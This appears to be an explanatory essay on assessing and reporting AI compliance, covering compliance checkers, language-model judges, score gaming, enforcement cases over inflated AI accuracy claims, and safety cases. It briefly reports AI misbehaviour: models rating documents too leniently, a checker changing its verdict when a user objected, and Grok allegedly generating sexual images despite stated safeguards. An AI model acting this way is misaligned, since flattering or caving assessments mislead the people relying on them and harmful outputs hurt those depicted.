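The program's weakness is that it accepts a supplier's answers without checking them, such as a "yes" to a question about whether the supplier examined its data for bias. Marino and colleagues left checking the answers and measuring the program's accuracy to future work, so their paper doesn't report how often the program agrees with experts. Its results can be relied on only if the supplier's claims are true and the program's rules match the law.

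The same weakness affects most of the compliance checkers available online. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of them, including COMPL-AI, and found none that checked whether a user's answers were complete and consistent. Ten of the 12 dealt with whether a system is prohibited or high-risk. Only four or five covered each of Articles 9 to 15, which contain the main requirements for high-risk systems. Checking those requirements takes evidence about data, logs and testing that a short questionnaire can't collect.

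Two of the checkers gave compliance scores, but it wasn't always clear what the scores were based on. Tao and colleagues warn that such a score may come from the user's own answers or from matching words in a document, without any test of the system. They conclude that the checkers can help with early orientation but may create a "false sense of compliance".

### Language models as judges

A language model can read a long technical file and compare it with the law, which a questionnaire can't do. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models do this, using 120 generated extracts from the technical files of fictional high-risk systems. Three legal experts rated how likely each extract was to comply with one article of the AI Act, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

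The experts often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. For one extract, about risk management in a credit-scoring system, one expert gave a rating of 1, meaning a breach was very likely, and the other two gave 5. Marino and colleagues took the middle rating as the reference answer, so a model that answered 5 would be marked exactly right. Its score would not show the disagreement, which a bank with a system like that would want to know about.

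The best of the ten models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' middle rating on 113 of the 120 extracts. Others were too lenient. OpenAI's o3 mini rated 54.2% of the extracts higher than the experts did and 1.7% lower. Asking GPT-4o for harsh and critical answers reduced its leniency but made its ratings less accurate in other respects. These are 2025 models, and current ones may well do better, but better models won't resolve disagreements among the experts.

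*PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, January 2026) applies the same idea to several laws at once. Developers fill in a detailed model card, which takes about half an hour. A language model (Claude Sonnet 4) then compares each section of the card with each relevant article of five policies: the EU's AI Act and its data protection law, privacy and AI laws from California and Colorado, and a proposed Canadian AI law. It rates each pair from 0 (full compliance) to 5 (a critical violation). The check takes less than two minutes and costs about $3.

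To validate PASTA, three lawyers independently rated 324 pairs of card sections and articles. Their agreement with each other on violations was 0.594, where 1 is perfect. PASTA's violation ratings had a correlation of 0.626 with the lawyers' median ratings, so the two ranked the pairs in a broadly similar order. PASTA came within one point of the lawyers on 94% of the pairs.

The 94% figure is less impressive than it looks, because most of the pairs involved little or no violation. If the lawyers rated 90 of 100 pairs as 0 or 1, a program that always answered 0 would be within one point on 90% of the pairs without finding any violations. PASTA does better than that, as the correlation shows, but it tended to underrate severe violations. Yang and colleagues call this conservative, but for a company that wants to avoid breaking the law, underrating a serious violation is less cautious than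 overrating one.

The choice of pairs also limits what the comparison can show. Yang and colleagues picked the card sections that PASTA had given the highest violation ratings, so the lawyers were less likely to see any section that PASTA had wrongly cleared. The lawyers rated only articles from the AI Act and the California privacy law, so the study doesn't show how accurate PASTA is on the other three policies. Both the lawyers and PASTA could also be wrong if a card described human oversight that didn't exist, because they were judging a description of each system.

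In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) put 110 questions about the AI Act to five purpose-built assistants and three off-the-shelf ones. They concluded that a purpose-built assistant doesn't necessarily give better answers.

### How to raise a score without fixing anything

Once a score affects sales or approvals, companies have a reason to raise it in the easiest way available. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being reliable when people make it a target. One participant in the PASTA study said that if the tool flagged something as a problem, they might just delete it from their documentation, which would raise the score without changing the system.

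Tao and colleagues describe a conversational compliance checker that first classified a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk after the user objected. The second answer was correct, but a user who was wrong could object in the same way and keep only the final reply.

There is little evidence on how common this is. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) simulates companies whose regulators publish machine-readable rules, which make it easier to find behaviour just inside the legal limit. On the simulation's scale, regularly updating the rules reduced harm to consumers only from 0.202 to 0.194, while updates designed to prevent gaming reduced it by 0.025. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) simulates tactics such as delaying reports and shopping around for a favourable definition, but states that its results give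 no estimate of how often real companies use them.

Some defences are fairly easy to apply. *AI Deployment Authorisation* would reject any claim about bias, robustness or oversight without supporting records. An assessor could also ask for earlier versions of a model card and look for warnings that disappeared after a poor score. Neither defence would catch a company that fabricates its records. Auditors with access to the original logs would need to check for that.

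### What scores are good for

Compliance scores are most useful inside an organisation, where the people who see a low rating can act on it. The scores can help them find gaps. COMPL-AI's 0 for traceability showed developers exactly what their models lacked, which an overall 0.84 couldn't do. Half of the 12 practitioners in the PASTA study discovered duties they hadn't considered, such as registering datasets. For this purpose, a tool can be wrong fairly often and still be worth $3, provided that someone checks its findings and doesn't treat a lack of findings as proof that nothing is missing.

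Scores can also help a team decide what to do first. PASTA displays its ratings as a coloured grid of laws against parts of the system, and participants used it to spot clusters of problems. A rating measures distance from a legal requirement, not the harm that could result, so the colours are only a starting point. If the loan-scoring firm has a 4 for an incomplete contact page and a 3 for untested accuracy on self-employed applicants, it should address the accuracy problem first because that could do more harm.

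The third use is to track one system over time, which works only if the method stays fixed. Updating the language model behind a checker can change the result even when the system being checked hasn't changed. Tao and colleagues ran one checker on the same case with two OpenAI models. It wrongly classified the system as prohibited with GPT-4o and correctly classified it as high-risk with GPT-5. The law changes too. The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act delayed deadlines and added prohibited practices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. A tool that still uses the original text would miss the new prohibitions.

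A company can separate the effects of both kinds of change from its own progress by rescoring its old documents. Suppose the loan-scoring firm scored 71 in January and 78 in September, and the checker switched to a new model and the amended law in between. If the January documents now score 77, six of the seven points came from the new model and law, and one from the firm's own work.

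## How can a report avoid claiming more than was shown?

A company that advertises a score or an error rate without good evidence may be breaking the law. California's SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. General consumer protection law covers many more claims, including those about how well a product works, and American regulators have already used it against AI companies.

### A claim of 98% and a result of 53%

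Workado sells a tool for detecting AI-written text. According to an official analysis in the Federal Register (2025), the company advertised over 98% accuracy on all types of text from programs like ChatGPT and Claude. In April 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising in the United States, brought a case alleging that independent testing had found the tool only 53% accurate on general-purpose content. Guessing would score 50% on a test with equal numbers of human and AI texts.

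Workado said it had developed the tool using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the company had trained the underlying model to classify only academic writing. If Workado had measured 98% accuracy on student essays, it could have advertised that figure for them.

The FTC argued that the claim was false, misleading or unsubstantiated. The third ground matters most for report writers, because a company can break the rule by making a claim before it has the evidence, even if its number later turns out to be right.

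Workado settled, so no court tested the allegations. The FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Workado can't advertise how well its AI detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" at the time, and it must keep that evidence. The FTC announced that the company must also email eligible customers about the settlement and file a compliance report after one year and in each of the following three years. It's less clear what evidence would be enough. Crowell & Moring, another law firm, expects the standard to require information about how the company trained and tested the model, according to its alert *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025).

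### One error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells AI tools that help hospitals write clinical documentation. Healthcare Dive reported that the company advertised that its products made "critical" hallucinations (statements that an AI system makes up) less than 0.001% of the time and "severe" ones in fewer than one case in 100,000, which is the same rate.

In 2024 the Texas Attorney General, Ken Paxton, alleged that the rates were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. They would certainly have been hard to establish. By the rule that n clean tests give an upper bound of about 3/n, Pieces would have needed this many checks without a single critical error:

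3 / 0.00001 = 300,000

Someone would have had to compare each of those documents with the patient's record. The rates also depend on what counts as "critical" or "severe", and Pieces developed the metrics itself.

Pieces and the Attorney General's office signed an assurance of voluntary compliance, a settlement in which the company makes promises without paying a penalty. If Pieces advertises metrics like its hallucination rate, it has to explain what they mean and how it calculates them. Pieces denies any wrongdoing and stands by its rate. It told HIPAA Journal that the agreement was only about the hallucination rate and that the Attorney General's press release misrepresented the agreement. The agreement lasts five years, until 2029, though the Attorney General's office can end it early at the company's request.

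### Disputed safety claims in 2026

Two newer disputes concern the kind of documents buyers use to judge AI suppliers. On 23 November 2026, Oregon and Virginia announced lawsuits against SpaceX, X and the former xAI companies behind the Grok chatbot. The states allege that Grok produced sexualised images of children and of adults who hadn't consented, while the companies told the public that their safeguards worked. *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety* (Robinson, 2026) lists the statements Oregon cites, including a "zero tolerance" policy, xAI's consumer terms and a model card for Grok 4 that described safeguards meant to block requests for child sexual abuse material.

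A spokesperson replied that the company acts against accounts and notifies law enforcement when users try to defeat its safeguards. The companies can still contest everything in the two complaints. Virginia's case depends entirely on what the companies said or concealed, while Oregon also challenges how they designed the product. Oregon can seek up to $25,000 for each wilful violation, while Virginia's limit is $2,500. Oregon wants the court to count every misrepresentation separately.

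The claim that a safeguard is meant to refuse certain requests is weaker than the claim that it does refuse them. Courts may have to decide which claim an ordinary reader would have understood the report to make. A developer can avoid this dispute by publishing how often the safeguard failed in tests and which product was tested.

Oregon's complaint also appears to overstate what the Washington Post reported. It cites the Post in alleging that xAI's entire safety organisation had only two or three people before an August 2025 launch. Robinson points out that the Post gave that number for a narrower AI safety team and reported that a handful of senior leaders handled other safety duties.

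The other dispute concerns Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work. In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower, using the name deepdelver, accused it of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001, the information-security standard, and of sending customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises the accusations. Deepdelver's *Delve* also alleges that the company hosts public "trust pages" listing security measures its clients never put in place.

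Delve has denied the allegations. TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve* reports that it later lost its relationship with the start-up investor Y Combinator, but losing an investor doesn't prove that any report was false. IANS warns that if certificates like these are flawed, the companies that relied on them may themselves be exposed to liability. A buyer can reduce that risk by asking the audit firm directly which tests it ran.

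### What a certified company may say about its product

An advertisement can also mislead when the documents behind it are genuine. Tarnbrook, an invented company, advertises Screen, its tool for sorting CVs for recruiters, as "ISO 42001 certified and 94% compliant with the EU AI Act". Tarnbrook holds a real ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and an assessor did calculate the 94%.

The first half of the claim breaks the rules on certification marks. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard that certifiers follow, a certified company can't put the certifier's mark on a product or its packaging, or use the mark in any way that people could take as approval of the product. The company may state on the packaging that it has a certified management system, but the statement must identify the company, the type of management system, the standard and the certifier, and it can't imply that the product itself is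 certified.

Screen is software and has no box, so it makes sense to apply the same test to the login page and the sales site.

| What Tarnbrook might publish | Is it acceptable? |
|---|---|
| "Screen is ISO 42001 certified" | No, because it presents the product as certified |
| The certifier's mark beside the button for buying Screen | No, because buyers would probably take it as approval of Screen |
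| "Tarnbrook holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Halden Certification for its AI management system", with the scope | Yes |

A client may not suggest that its certificate covers sites or activities outside the certificate's scope. Tarnbrook's certificate covers the development of recruitment software in Dublin. It doesn't cover the team in Kraków that sets up Screen for each employer and chooses the score below which Screen rejects an applicant.

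If a client misuses the mark, the certifier has to act. It can ask for a correction, suspend or withdraw the certificate, publicise the misuse or go to court. These powers come from the certifier's contract with its client. They are little help against a company that has no certifier and invents its own badge, so consumer law has to deal with those cases.

### Where the 94% came from

Screen is a high-risk system under the AI Act because employers use it to filter job applicants. Tarnbrook's assessor divided the Act's rules for such systems into 62 requirements that apply to Screen. It examined 50 of them and found that Screen met 47:

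47 / 50 = 94%

The other 12 requirements disappeared from the calculation. The share that the assessor has shown Screen to meet is:

47 / 62 = 76%

The true figure is 76% if Screen meets none of the 12 unchecked requirements, and 95% (59 out of 62) if it meets all of them. For the advertised 94% to be right, Screen would have to meet at least 11 of the 12.

Leaving out unexamined items makes a score easy to inflate. If the assessor had checked only the ten simplest requirements and found them all met, Tarnbrook could have advertised a score of 100% even though it had evidence for only 16% of the list.

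The 76% isn't a good headline either, and a breakdown by subject is more useful. Another assessor might divide the same law into 40 or 90 requirements and get a different percentage for the same tool. Because a provider has to meet every duty, three failures are enough to make Screen non-compliant once the rules apply.

| Subject | Apply | Met | Unmet | Not examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
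| Data | 9 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Technical documentation and logs | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Instructions for use | 9 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Human oversight | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 8 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Quality management and monitoring after sale | 13 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 62 | 47 | 3 | 12 |

Nine of the 12 gaps concern data and technical performance, which are hard to check by reading documents and are the subjects most likely to affect whether a good applicant gets an interview. The assessor therefore has little reason to assume that Screen would do as well on the missing 12 as on the other 50.

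### The claim rewritten

An accurate version is much longer:

> From 5 to 23 October 2026, the consultancy Oakes Daly assessed version 3.2 of Screen, Tarnbrook's tool for sorting CVs, against 62 requirements that it drew from the EU AI Act, whose high-risk rules will apply to such tools from 2 December 2027. Oakes Daly found that Screen met 47 requirements. Of these findings, 31 rest on documents alone, nine on documents and interviews, and seven on tests of version 3.2. Oakes Daly counted one logging requirement as met although four days of logs from August were missing. It found that Screen did not meet three requirements: Tarnbrook checked its training data for bias by sex but not by age or ethnic origin, the instructions for use do not state Screen's tested accuracy, and a recruiter cannot reverse a rejection after Screen has emailed it to the applicant. Oakes Daly did not examine the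 other 12 requirements. Those on data cover where the data came from, how Tarnbrook labelled them, whether they represent applicants well enough, and whether they suit the countries where employers use Screen. Those on technical performance cover whether Screen performs consistently over time, copes with faults, and resists unauthorised changes, tampered training data and CVs written to trick it. Those on procedures cover how Tarnbrook monitors Screen after sale, reports serious incidents, and corrects or withdraws a faulty version. Tarnbrook paid for this assessment, and Oakes Daly helped to write the risk management procedures that it assessed. Tarnbrook holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Halden Certification for its AI management system for developing recruitment software in Dublin. The certificate is not an approval of Screen and does not cover the Kraków team that sets it up for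 employers. These findings expire on 23 April 2027, or earlier if Tarnbrook changes the model.

Tarnbrook's sales staff would reasonably object to this, because if a competitor advertises "94% compliant" while Tarnbrook publishes three failures, the less honest company may win the contract. Tarnbrook could fix the three problems before it advertises, or leave compliance out of its advertisements and give the full report only to serious buyers. Regulators can also help by penalizing claims like the competitor's that leave out the failures.

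### What each part of the report is for

Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to have a standard structure covering scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Tarnbrook's case shows why a report needs a lot of detail under those headings.

The opening sentences limit the claim to one version, one set of requirements and one period. Without them, a buyer in 2027 could apply the findings to version 4. The report should also define any word that could refer to different levels of success. "Met", for instance, could mean that Tarnbrook has a procedure or that the procedure works.

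Readers can judge how far to trust the positive findings if they know how many rest on each type of evidence. Only seven of the 62 requirements are supported by a test. Documents are good evidence that Tarnbrook keeps a technical file, but weak evidence that recruiters understand Screen's scores. The full report should therefore give the type of evidence for each requirement, with the date and the version.

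Exceptions are problems that an assessor found and decided were not serious enough to change a result. A buyer may disagree. For example, four missing days of logs would matter a lot to an employer that rejected 2,000 people in those days.

The report should give the uncertainty of every measured rate. Suppose that in one of the seven tests, Oakes Daly gave Screen 400 CVs from qualified applicants and it wrongly rejected 12. That is 3%, but with a sample this size the 95% range is roughly 2% to 5%. If 40 of the applicants had taken a career break and Screen rejected three of them, the rate for that group is 7.5%, with a range of about 3% to 20%. A sample of 40 is too small to show whether Screen treats people with career breaks worse, so the report should say that the question is open and suggest a larger test.

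Some uncertainty cannot be calculated. If two assessors disagreed about whether the bias checks were adequate, for example, the report should record the disagreement as well as the final decision.

Disclosing a conflict of interest lets readers adjust for it themselves. Oakes Daly helped to write the procedures behind the eight findings on risk management. A sceptical buyer can ask someone else to check those eight and set them aside, which leaves 39 requirements out of 62, or 63%. A general statement that the assessor "maintains its independence" wouldn't show the buyer which findings to set aside.

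Tarnbrook should also see a draft, because outsiders get facts wrong. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. Tarnbrook could show that Oakes Daly had read an old version of the instructions, for example, but it couldn't insist on a softer word than "unmet". Publishing a list of the changes made after the company's review would let readers see whether the assessor had corrected only factual errors.

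### When the findings should lapse

An expiry date is easy to write but fairly crude, since Tarnbrook could retrain the model the day after publication. Brundage and colleagues propose that findings state the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically when an important one stops being true. For Screen, the list might look like this:

| Event | What lapses |
|---|---|
| Tarnbrook retrains or replaces the model | The findings based on tests, and any documents that describe the old model |
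| An employer changes the cut-off score | The error rates, for that employer |
| Tarnbrook rewrites the instructions for use | The nine findings on instructions |
| The EU amends the high-risk rules | The affected entries in the list of 62 |
| Halden suspends the certificate or reduces its scope | The paragraph about the certificate |
| Screen causes a serious incident | Nothing automatically, but Oakes Daly reviews every finding connected with the cause |

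Someone has to notice these events. Tarnbrook knows when it retrains the model, but it may not know that an employer has raised the cut-off from 60 to 75. Either the contract should make the employer responsible for retesting, or Screen should report such changes to Tarnbrook automatically. A web page should also show whether the report is still valid, because people will keep forwarding the PDF for years.

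### Safety cases

A list of 62 findings doesn't show whether Screen is safe to use, because together they might not support that conclusion. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other industries address this by writing a safety case. It begins with a claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use, followed by an argument for the claim, with evidence for each step.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes a safety case, which assesses one system, from a developer's safety framework, which is a policy for the whole organisation. A developer could use a safety case to explain how it applied the more subjective parts of its framework. For example, if the framework promises "appropriate" safeguards, the developer would have to argue in the safety case that the safeguards it chose are appropriate for that system.

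Writing out the argument is useful because it exposes missing steps. Here is a first attempt for Screen:

| Part | Tarnbrook's draft | The gap |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Screen never costs a qualified applicant an interview | Screen wrongly rejected about 3% in the test, so everything depends on someone catching those errors |
| Argument | A recruiter reviews every rejection and corrects mistakes | Screen emails the rejection first, and the recruiter can't reverse it |
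| Evidence | A written review procedure | The procedure exists, but nobody has checked whether recruiters follow it |

In the list of 62, the review procedure counts as met and the irreversible email counts as one failure out of three. The argument shows that the failure makes the procedure useless. Tarnbrook could hold each email until a recruiter approves it, then measure how many wrong rejections the recruiters catch. It would also have to replace "never" with a rate.

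OpenAI has started to use safety cases for its most capable models. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, introduces safety cases into the company's own process and requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

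The timing is better than that of the system card, which usually appears after the release decision. A training run can be dangerous before any customer sees the model, as OpenAI's incidents showed. But if a safety case stays inside the company, outsiders have only a statement that it exists, which is the weakest kind of claim. OpenAI's embedded assessors could add a lot by reading the arguments and publishing the weakest steps.

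Critics object that safety cases invite one-sided argument, because the author starts from the conclusion that the system is safe and looks for evidence to support it, usually with a launch date approaching. One such safety case covered Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with a long flying record was safe anyway.

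The objection is strong, but it also applies to other kinds of report. Tarnbrook's 94% came from a checklist, and it was one-sided because of what the assessor left out. A safety case at least makes its assumptions visible to critics. "The aircraft has flown safely for decades" looks much weaker as a written step in an argument than as a belief everyone in the room shares.

A company can reduce the bias by paying a second team to write the opposing case, with the same access to evidence and credit for every flaw it finds. For Screen, that team might send in 100 strong CVs with odd formatting and count how many applicants get a rejection email before a recruiter looks at their CVs. Tarnbrook should agree beforehand how many such rejections would stop the launch.
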